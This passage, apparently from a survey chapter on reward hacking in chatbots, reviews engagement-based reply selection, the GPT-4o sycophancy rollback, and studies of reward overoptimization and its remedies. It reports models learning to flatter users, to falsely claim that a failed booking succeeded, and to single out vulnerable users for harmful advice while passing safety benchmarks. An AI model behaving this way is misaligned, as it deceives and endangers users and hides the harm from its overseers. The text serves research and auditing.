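- Retry: a reply is good unless the user presses the button that asks for a different one.
- Stars: a reply is good if the user gives it enough stars out of four. The app asks for a rating on 5% of replies.

The continuation label counts the last replies in a conversation as bad. This avoids a flaw in the 2019 length reward, which could give the most credit to the reply just before the user left.

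The chatbot was not trained on these labels. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot usually drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. This method, best-of-N selection, changes the chatbot's replies less than reinforcement learning can, because no reply can become more than N times as likely as it was before. In the earlier invented example with three replies, picking the best of four drafts raises mean quality from 3.86 to 4.66, and the gibberish appears 4% of the time. With 20 drafts, the gibberish appears 18% of the time and mean quality is 4.27.

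Irvine and colleagues gave one group of users the chatbot with selection and another group the chatbot without it. Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. With 12 million training examples, selecting for continuation lengthened conversations by 51%, and selecting against retries lengthened them by 21%.

They also ran a 30-day test on new users, in groups of at least 10,000. Retention here means the share of users still chatting on day 30. All figures are changes relative to the chatbot without selection.

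| What the network predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have stayed, the best version would keep 13. The paper gives no absolute figures, so the real numbers could be higher or lower.

Conversation length was a poor guide even to retention, the company's own goal. Selecting for continuation lengthened conversations the most and raised retention the least. The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points. If these are standard errors, the gap of 12.6 points between the first two rows is about twice its own standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The version with the 30.3% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, although the abstract says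 that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%.

Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Users' star ratings were less useful than their behaviour. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a network that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5). A network that predicted ratings of three stars or more increased length by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

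Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Based on the researchers' fitted line, a dataset as small as the one Jaques and colleagues used in 2020 would have produced a gain of about 3%. This gives some support to their suspicion that they had too little data, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

Chai has an obvious interest in these results. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as "the overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise", and they treat engagement as the most important property of a social chatbot. Their outcome measures cover only what users did in the app, not whether people were glad to have spent the extra time or what the selected replies were like. The paper also looks unfinished, with "X%" still in place of at least one result. Still, a gain in retention across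 groups of this size is hard to dismiss, because people who find a bot tedious can stop opening the app.

### What users know that annotators don't

There is a serious case for training on user reactions, even setting revenue aside. The usual alternative is to pay people to compare replies. An annotator reading someone else's conversation can tell whether a reply is grammatical and relevant, but doesn't know what that person wanted from the conversation. Irvine and colleagues add that annotators find it difficult to rank replies by how engaging they are. An annotator also can't report whether they would come back in a month.

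Annotators also see a different mix of conversations from the ones users have. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, argue that current users are the closest available match to future users. Few users want to rate replies, and those who do may rate unreliably, but everyone who chats leaves signals, such as the length and mood of their messages, that cost nothing extra to collect.

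A company can also keep collecting user reactions. Pang and colleagues suggest that if training makes a bot ask too many questions, users will react badly to the new version and the next round of training can correct it. The bots that Jaques and colleagues trained on fixed recordings never got this correction. But this process only corrects habits that users dislike. If users enjoy being flattered, another round of feedback will produce more flattery.

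### Selecting for length or for joy

Pang and colleagues tested these signals on BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They used 3.1 million of its messages and as many from users, recorded between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get the desired reaction. The 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot then generated 20 replies to each message, and the program picked the one that the classifier rated most likely to get that reaction. Like Chai, they did not use reinforcement learning.

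They had hoped to use the number of turns left in the conversation, but their classifiers predicted it with less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Instead, the classifiers predicted whether the user replied at all, or whether the next message had at least 5 or 20 words. Other versions required the next message to have at least five words and to express a particular sentiment, or joy, as measured by existing emotion classifiers.

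Five crowdworkers compared each selected reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons the selected reply won minus the share it lost. GPT-3.5 judged the other three properties and agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

| Selected for | Lead over ordinary replies | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary replies) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
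| Highest probability | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| User writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive or neutral reaction | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive reaction | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reaction | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial messages, and crowdworkers saw no improvement. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have provoked people into answering once more. Selecting for joy halved the rate of controversial messages and produced messages that people preferred.

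Each row's percentages come from 200 replies. With samples of that size, the fall from 17.0% to 8.5% is larger than chance would usually produce, while the rise to 24.5% is borderline. The differences in unfriendliness could all be due to chance. The evidence that selecting for joy makes a bot more agreeable is therefore stronger than the evidence that selecting for length makes it hostile. The evidence about length also comes mostly from one signal, since selecting for messages of 20 words or more did not change the rate of controversial replies.

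That signal gave the largest lead, 12 points, which is the study's best evidence that reactions carry useful information. The crowdworkers were not the users whose reactions had trained the classifier, so the classifier had learned something that other people also valued. The lead may be a little inflated, because the researchers collected a second batch of 100 comparisons only for signals that had done well in the first.

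Selecting replies by any of the signals made the bot seek more information, mostly by asking questions. Some of this increase is unrelated to users, because picking the most probable reply also raised the rate, from 32.5% to 43.0%. But selecting for a positive or neutral reaction raised it to 60.0%, and the share of replies that sought irrelevant information rose from 3% to 8%. Earlier rewards had directly rewarded asking questions, and here the behavior returned as a way to get people to write more.

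A low rate of controversy isn't always desirable either. Pang and colleagues point out that it may keep a bot from discussing social injustice or a user's bad day, because such conversations rarely end joyfully.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

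OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

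The thumbs ratings were one of several changes, which also involved the model's memory of past chats and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.2 points in favour of the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.1 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training will reinforce it.

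The company had several kinds of test, and most of them looked good:

- Its automatic evaluations covered subjects such as maths, coding and general chat, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers chatted with the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

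The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-up would tend to pass. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and OpenAI released the update despite their doubts because users had responded positively.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

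In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later, longer account, it said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

These accounts are the best available evidence on a reward of this kind in a product with so many users, but they do not come from an experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish the weights of the signals or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

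### Models that learn which users to exploit

Deliberately training a model to harm real users would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, and these simulated users rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to make replies with especially good ratings more likely and replies with especially bad ratings less likely.

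They tried this in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having tried it, because the simulated experience is pleasant | To leave out the risks |
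| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The ratings in these settings favoured the harmful behaviour. The model refused nearly all of it at first, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful support. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to pick them out, and it gave everyone else sensible advice. It could do so even when the text didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

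The reward leads to this behavior because a model can please both groups only by telling them apart and giving them different advice. The behavior is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and there was no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable.

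Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned a subtler tactic, discouraging people from taking the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter let such replies through, so training reinforced them.

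The main weakness of the study is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, and they concede that the setting with the pleasant experience is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if some people reward a chatbot for bad advice and the model can recognise them. It can't show how many real people would do this, or whether their messages would identify them as clearly as a written background does. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information about its users, and OpenAI reports that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases.

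The small models of 2019 and 2020 could hardly have learned this, because they seem to have made little use of the conversation. They used the same exploits with every user, and their English tended to suffer, so anyone who talked to them could tell that something was wrong. A large model can write a fluent reply that suits one particular user, so the exploit looks like good service until someone checks the facts or compares the reply with the advice that other users get.

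Size is only part of the explanation, because the simulated users also had a personal history that the earlier bots were not given. Large models still learn crude tricks when these earn a higher reward, such as the fixed reply "Thought Process:".

### Rewards from simulated emotions

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show a danger, but a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent used them to make a model more empathetic. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on conversations with a simulated person who wants emotional support.

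Each simulated person has a personality, a detailed problem, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden wish, such as wanting to be listened to. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the part. The person also has an emotion score from 0 to 100, which changes after every reply:

1. DeepSeek-V3 works out what the reply was trying to say and whether it serves the person's purpose and hidden wish.
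2. It writes down what the person would think and feel on reading it.
3. It turns this into a change of between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the score.
4. It writes the person's next message in a matching mood.

The conversation ends when the person is satisfied, gives up or runs out of turns. The reward is

final emotion score ÷ 100.

If the person's emotion score is 80 at the end of the conversation, the model therefore receives a reward of 0.8. This score reflects much more than the sentiment rewards of 2019 did. For example, "That's great, I'm so happy!" would no longer do well with someone whose dog has just died. Because the reward is based on the end of the conversation, it can also reinforce a reply that doesn't help until several turns later.

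Wang and colleagues trained four versions of the model, using two policy-gradient methods, each with and without a step where the model first plans its reply in writing. Before training, the model's average emotion score on 100 new scenarios was 13.3. The trained versions scored between 61.7 and 79.2, and the best was PPO with planning. In that version, the share of conversations that ended badly, with a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. Its maths and coding scores changed little, from 77.8 to 76.6 and from 26.7 to 28.0 respectively.

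Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator gives its reasons for each change in the emotion score. The word usually means that a program can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with the correct one. There is no correct emotion score to compare with, only one language model's opinion of how an imaginary person would feel. Wang and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly with established psychological measures, but earlier metrics also had good correlations before anyone trained against them.

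DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, and the paper's other measures of empathy also come from language models. No people rated conversations with the trained model. On emotional support, the best version scored 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. On everyday conversation, tested with the same kind of simulator, it scored 62.1, up from 37.8 before this training but well below GPT-4o's 80.9. This gap suggests that some of the gain was specific to the training scenarios.

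The researchers say their method resists reward hacking, and their main evidence is that the model did not earn its reward by writing longer replies. That rules out length as an exploit, but generic reassurance and praise are more plausible ones here. The versions without planning tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", much as the small models of 2019 had. The model also used markedly more praise as training went on, and the ordinary simulator could respond well to general encouragement even when the reply missed the person's purpose.

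The training scenarios reward some flattery by design. In 66 of the 500, the person believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other side to agree, and the model earns reward for agreeing whether or not the person was at fault. Another 57 reward sincere praise for what the person did. The mixture limits the damage, because a model that only flattered would do badly on the 66 scenarios that call for critical analysis of the problem and the 66 that call for help with self-reflection. But the person's wish is hidden from the model, and the surest way to earn a high average reward is to learn which people want agreement and give it to them. Williams and colleagues' model did the same with its vulnerable users, under a reward that was designed to be harmful.

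Wang and colleagues built a stricter simulator that revealed less about the person's wishes and responded well only to replies that addressed them. It reacted positively to 33% of a standard set of replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulator. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the stricter simulator tested it. Some of that fall is due to the harder test, and without the untrained model's score on the same test, it is difficult to say how much of the gain from training remained.

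Training with the stricter simulator produced worse models. The version with planning scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test, and the one without it scored 19.8, hardly above the untrained model. Both also did worse on the strict test than the models trained with the easier simulator. The researchers think this happened because the model rarely got a positive reaction it could learn from.

### Warmth and accuracy

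Even if people confirmed that a model had become more comforting, it might have become less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with chatbots, had each rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models to imitate the results. Their study isn't an example of reward hacking, because they didn't use reinforcement learning or any reward. It shows that training a model to be warmer may also make it less reliable, even when the training examples were meant to change only the style.

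To check that the models had become warmer, they used an automatic metric. It asks an older language model, GPT-2, how much more likely a text is after words like "The friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". In essence,

warmth = log p(text | a friend said it) − log p(text | a stranger said it).

The metric says nothing about whether the text is true.

The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

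When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without the sadness. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Expressing anger or happiness made no clear difference to the gap.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, and they were consistently more accurate than the warm versions. Instructing those two models to be warm also raised their error rates, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. The warm style itself therefore seems to cause the extra errors. One possible reason is that the models learned from people who often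 soften or avoid unwelcome facts when they write warmly.

A reward for warmth could do the same harm, and a developer might not notice. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, with one exception, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on their empathetic model, covering maths, coding and following instructions. Its steady scores on these tests don't show whether it would correct a grieving user who had misunderstood the dose of a medicine.

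## Choosing, limiting and auditing a reward

Developers who find that training for warmth reduces accuracy may not be able to avoid such side effects by choosing another reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no proxy is safe to train on if the policy can vary its probabilities freely. Developers therefore have to limit how far they train against a reward, and check what the training produces.

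### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order:

proxy(new policy) > proxy(old policy), but quality(new policy) < quality(old policy),

where both sides are averages over everything the policy might do. Training that moved from the old policy to the new one would raise the reward and make the conversations worse.

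Their main theorem covers any set of policies in which every probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all the policies exactly as true quality does, or if either the proxy or true quality gives every policy the same value. A proxy that does this is useless for training. Keeping only the policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because their probabilities can still shift in this way. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Chat with a maximum length fits if the "situation" includes the whole conversation so far.

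The earlier example shows why the condition is so strict. The three replies had qualities of 3 ("I like jazz."), 5 ("What do you play?") and 1 ("what what where??"). A new reward that gives them 0, 1 and −2 ranks them correctly. But a policy that replies "What do you play?" 60% of the time and "what what where??" 40% of the time has an average quality of 3.4 and an average reward of −0.2, while a policy that always replies "I like jazz." has a quality of 3 and a reward of 0. Training on this reward could therefore move from the first policy to the second and lower quality. Rewards of 0, 1 and −1 would be safe because the gaps between them are in the same proportion as the gaps in quality, but a developer who knew those proportions for every possible reply would hardly need a proxy.

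Safe proxies are easier to find when the policy can only choose from a finite list of behaviours. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though this ignores the kitchen. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because this ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. They proved that for any finite list of policies, there is a safe proxy that leaves something out in this way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to exclude a degenerate case. Dialogue models choose replies by probability, so the stricter theorem fits them better, although no real network can represent every possible policy.

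As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, a hackable proxy won't necessarily cause harm. Training may never reach the two policies it misranks, or they may hardly differ in quality. A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is more useful to a developer. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with quality under the base model, but the policy that maximises the proxy is worse than the base model. The offline bots of 2020 are an example, since people rated them below their base model.

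### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can move from its base before quality declines. They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and found that two formulas fitted their results:

best-of-N selection: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β log d).

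The gain is the improvement in true score over the base model. The constant α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly it starts to mislead. With best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. The two methods also use KL differently, so a KL divergence that is safe for one can't be assumed safe for the other. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

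Human ratings on this scale would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It labelled pairs of replies, smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the policy was optimised against the smaller models. The curves therefore show how the smaller models' scores diverge from the larger model's on general instructions, and the constants for a chat metric could be very different. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

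More data for the proxy helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. By this formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about a quarter. It also suggests that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, because moving further from the base model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. None of this helps a hand-written rule. A program that counts question marks doesn't learn from comparisons, so collecting more of them won't bring it closer to what people want.

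### Stopping each metric at its own level

A combined reward has a further problem, because one of its metrics may stop being useful long before another. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this with GPT-2 and the DailyDialog conversations. They used two rewards:

- METEOR measures how closely the wording of a reply matches the recorded human reply, and accepts synonyms.
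- The intent reward is 1 if a classifier finds that the reply has the same purpose as the recorded one, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise.

They first trained models on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate quality score. Each time, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward level where quality peaked the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the quality scores as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward levels from the two proxy points, and models trained to reach that pair did better.

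An invented formula shows how such a shift can happen. Let x and y be the levels of two metrics, and let

quality = x + y − x² − y² − xy.

When only one metric is used, its best level is 0.5, which gives a quality of 0.25. Setting both metrics to 0.5 also gives 0.25, so adding the second brings no improvement. The best choice is one third for each, which gives a quality of 0.33. The term −xy represents the harm the metrics do together, for instance by pushing the model towards the same few phrases. If each metric instead reduced the other's harm, the best level for each would be above 0.5.

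Moskovitz and colleagues built the levels into training as constraints. In the version that worked best, the model stays as close as it can to the base model, subject to

average METEOR = 0.23 and average intent = 0.48.

Each metric has a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the metric's average is below its target, so improving that metric increases the reward more. It falls when the average is above the target and can become negative, so that a further increase reduces the reward. Once the model reaches both targets, it can only improve by staying closer to the base model. A looser version only required the averages to be at least as high as the targets. Its intent score kept rising, and its final quality was slightly lower.

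Both versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and the stricter one was also more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the same idea to a single learned reward model, repeating the search for the peak several times and using the most conservative result.

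Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality without human ratings, by averaging three word-overlap scores and three measures of variety. They chose these six because training on METEOR or intent would eventually lower them. The experiment shows that constraints can hold a metric at a chosen level, but choosing the level requires human ratings. The constraints also apply only to averages, so a model could meet a target of questions in two-thirds of replies by asking one in every reply in two out of three conversations and none in the third.

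### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the base model on average, but it may still allow a few absurd replies with enormous scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse this by writing the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose the chance of an error of size x is about 1/x². A reply with an error of 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. If the policy raises this to one in a thousand, its average reward rises by 1 and its KL divergence from the base model rises by about 0.006. A reply with an error of a million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in a million also adds 1 to the average reward, but adds only 0.000013 to the KL divergence. By choosing ever more extreme replies, the policy can reach any average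 reward with almost no KL divergence, while its quality stays close to the base model's. Errors with this property are called heavy-tailed.

Now suppose the chance of an error of size x falls as e⁻ˣ, which is light-tailed. The same gain of 1 requires a KL of 0.94 with an error of 100 and 0.99 with an error of 1,000, so more extreme replies don't reduce the KL needed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality indefinitely. Requiring errors to be unrelated to quality is a strong condition. In the example with three replies, the most overrated reply was also the worst, and weakening the penalty ruined the model even though no reward exceeded 3.

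Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. When they searched for text that the larger model would give an extreme score, the highest score they found was only 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the text was so improbable that a KL penalty would have made it useless. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely with reward models like these. Hand-written counts are more suspect, because a user can type "ha" two hundred times. A cap removes this risk, since a reward with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail in the relevant sense.

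When a reward has ordinary errors, a KL penalty may do little more than slow training. Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended on how far the policy had moved from the base model, with or without a penalty. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings.

### Several scorers instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

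Suppose four scorers give a reply 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The average is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the average minus half the variance is 0. A second reply gets 1.5 from all five scorers, so it scores 1.5 under every method. The first reply ranks higher under the plain average, possibly only because of a flaw in the fifth scorer. The second ranks higher under the other two methods.

Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. A 7-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people. With best-of-N selection, the ensembles' final scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single scorers. Taking the plain average of an ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious methods prevented it. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL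 penalty eliminated it. A single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced performance.

An ensemble of scorers helps only where their scores differ. Scorers trained on the same comparisons share many of the same gaps, and copies of a hand-written rule always give identical scores. The table compares ensembles with the other remedies.

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
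|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Exploits of one metric that score badly on another, such as repeating a question despite a repetition penalty | Replies that satisfy every metric but say nothing; weights that stop working when training lasts longer |
| Cap or target level | Extreme scores, and more of a feature than people like | Worthless replies that reach the permitted level |
| KL penalty | Sudden drift into text that the base model would hardly ever write | Tricks that the base model already uses, such as stock questions; rare replies with enormous scores |
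| Ensemble of scorers | Errors peculiar to one network | Errors that all the scorers make; flaws in hand-written rules |

These remedies can complement each other because each misses different problems. But if a metric measures the wrong thing, the model can still learn the wrong behavior, though in a milder form, even with all four in place. The developer therefore still has to examine the metric and the trained model.

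### An audit in seven steps

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that a bad reward is rejected early. Each would have caught a problem described in earlier sections.

1. Write the cheapest high-scoring replies by hand. This would have shown that a copy of the user's message gets the highest possible similarity score.
2. Train a model against the metric alone, with no other rewards and no KL penalty, and see what it learns. This is how Deriu and colleagues found the fixed reply about a car that scored 0.99 on MAUDE.
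3. Have people rate conversations at several levels of the metric, and plot the ratings. See and colleagues' reward for rare words improved engagement at a weight of 4 and damaged it at 8.
4. During training, watch measures that aren't part of the reward, such as diversity. The version of Quark with the lowest toxicity had lost about half its variety of word pairs.
5. Have people chat with both the trained model and the base model, without telling them which is which. Saleh and colleagues' single-reward study left out the base model, so it couldn't show whether any of the rewards had helped.
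6. Read transcripts. The bot that told an abusive user about its sunroom had an excellent toxicity score.
7. Repeat the checks after each change to the model, the data or the reward. The changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial alone.

### Auditing the question reward

A developer who tested the offline question rule with low-effort replies would find within minutes that it gives "What?" the full reward after any message. The developer might then require a question to have at least three words and to be new to the conversation.

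Training a model on the original rule alone would expose the repeated question that Saleh and colleagues' REINFORCE bot learned to ask. With the new rule, the model might fill in a template instead, asking "do you like cats?" and then "do you like dogs?" Sampling 1,000 of the base model's replies to each of a few messages and reading the highest-scoring ones gives a preview that takes less compute than training. Estimating how often the base model already produces each trick from the first step also helps, because Lyu and colleagues' work suggests that training may miss a serious flaw if the model rarely exploits it. The handwritten tricks should therefore stay on the list even if this model doesn't learn them.

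The plot of ratings against question rate would show that more questions aren't always better. In See and colleagues' data, engagement ratings peaked when about two-thirds of replies contained questions, and listening ratings peaked at about half. The engagement peak was slight, so about half is a sensible starting target. But those questions came from a model that had learned when people ask them, and a model rewarded for asking questions may ask worse ones at the same rate. The developer should therefore plot ratings again for the model in training.

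Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a way to forecast the start of this curve before any training. It needs a set of replies that each have several human ratings, and it approximates the gain in quality as

gain ≈ A √K + B K,

where K is the KL divergence. A is √2 times the covariance of reward and rating, divided by the standard deviation of the reward, so it depends on how well the two agree overall. B depends on how good the replies with unusually high or low rewards are. A negative B means that the gain will soon level off.

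In the three-reply example, where the reward counts question words, A = 1.06 and B = −0.97. With a penalty strength of 1.5, K is 0.093. The forecast gain is 0.32 points using the first term alone and 0.23 using both, while the true gain is 0.20. The forecast is less accurate with a penalty strength of 1, at 0.29 against a true gain of 0.16. For this reason, Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to K = 0.10. The method also depends on the sample. If the rated replies did not include the gibberish, the forecast at strength 1.5 would be 0.44, more than twice the true gain.

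On summaries, translations and stories, their forecasts were more accurate with both terms than with the first alone. They did not test dialogue. When they trained a model, with a reward model judging quality, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gives.

During training, a useful held-out measure for this reward is the number of different questions the model asks. If questions become twice as common while the number of different ones falls sharply, the model is repeating a few questions. A developer who adds this measure to the reward should find another to hold out. For learned rewards, Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of human preferences in two and trained one reward model on each half. The experiment trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first stopped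 carrying over to the second. This method can't detect a bias that both halves of the data contain, such as a preference for flattery.

In the chats with people, low diversity ratings would expose the bot that repeats questions. Detecting milder harm takes a larger study, for which Saleh estimates about 145 workers. The workers should rate listening and engagement separately, and the developer shouldn't count long chats in the bot's favour.

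Reading transcripts can show whether the questions make sense, which neither version of the rule checks. The reader should look at the conversations with the highest reward, where exploits are most likely, and at a random sample. If a problem affects 2% of conversations, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected conversation.

### Checking a scorer after the model has changed

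The last step has a trap of its own, which Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe. Suppose a good reply must contain a question and must also make sense. A developer has a perfect question detector and checks it by measuring how often it scores a good reply above a bad one, with ties counting as half. For a perfect detector, this figure is

1 − q/2,

where q is the share of bad replies that contain a question. If q is 20% before training, the detector gets 0.90. After training, the model asks a question almost every time, so nearly all its bad replies fail because they don't make sense. If q is now 96%, the same detector gets 0.52, barely better than guessing. The detector is as good as before, but the model has stopped making the mistake that it detects.

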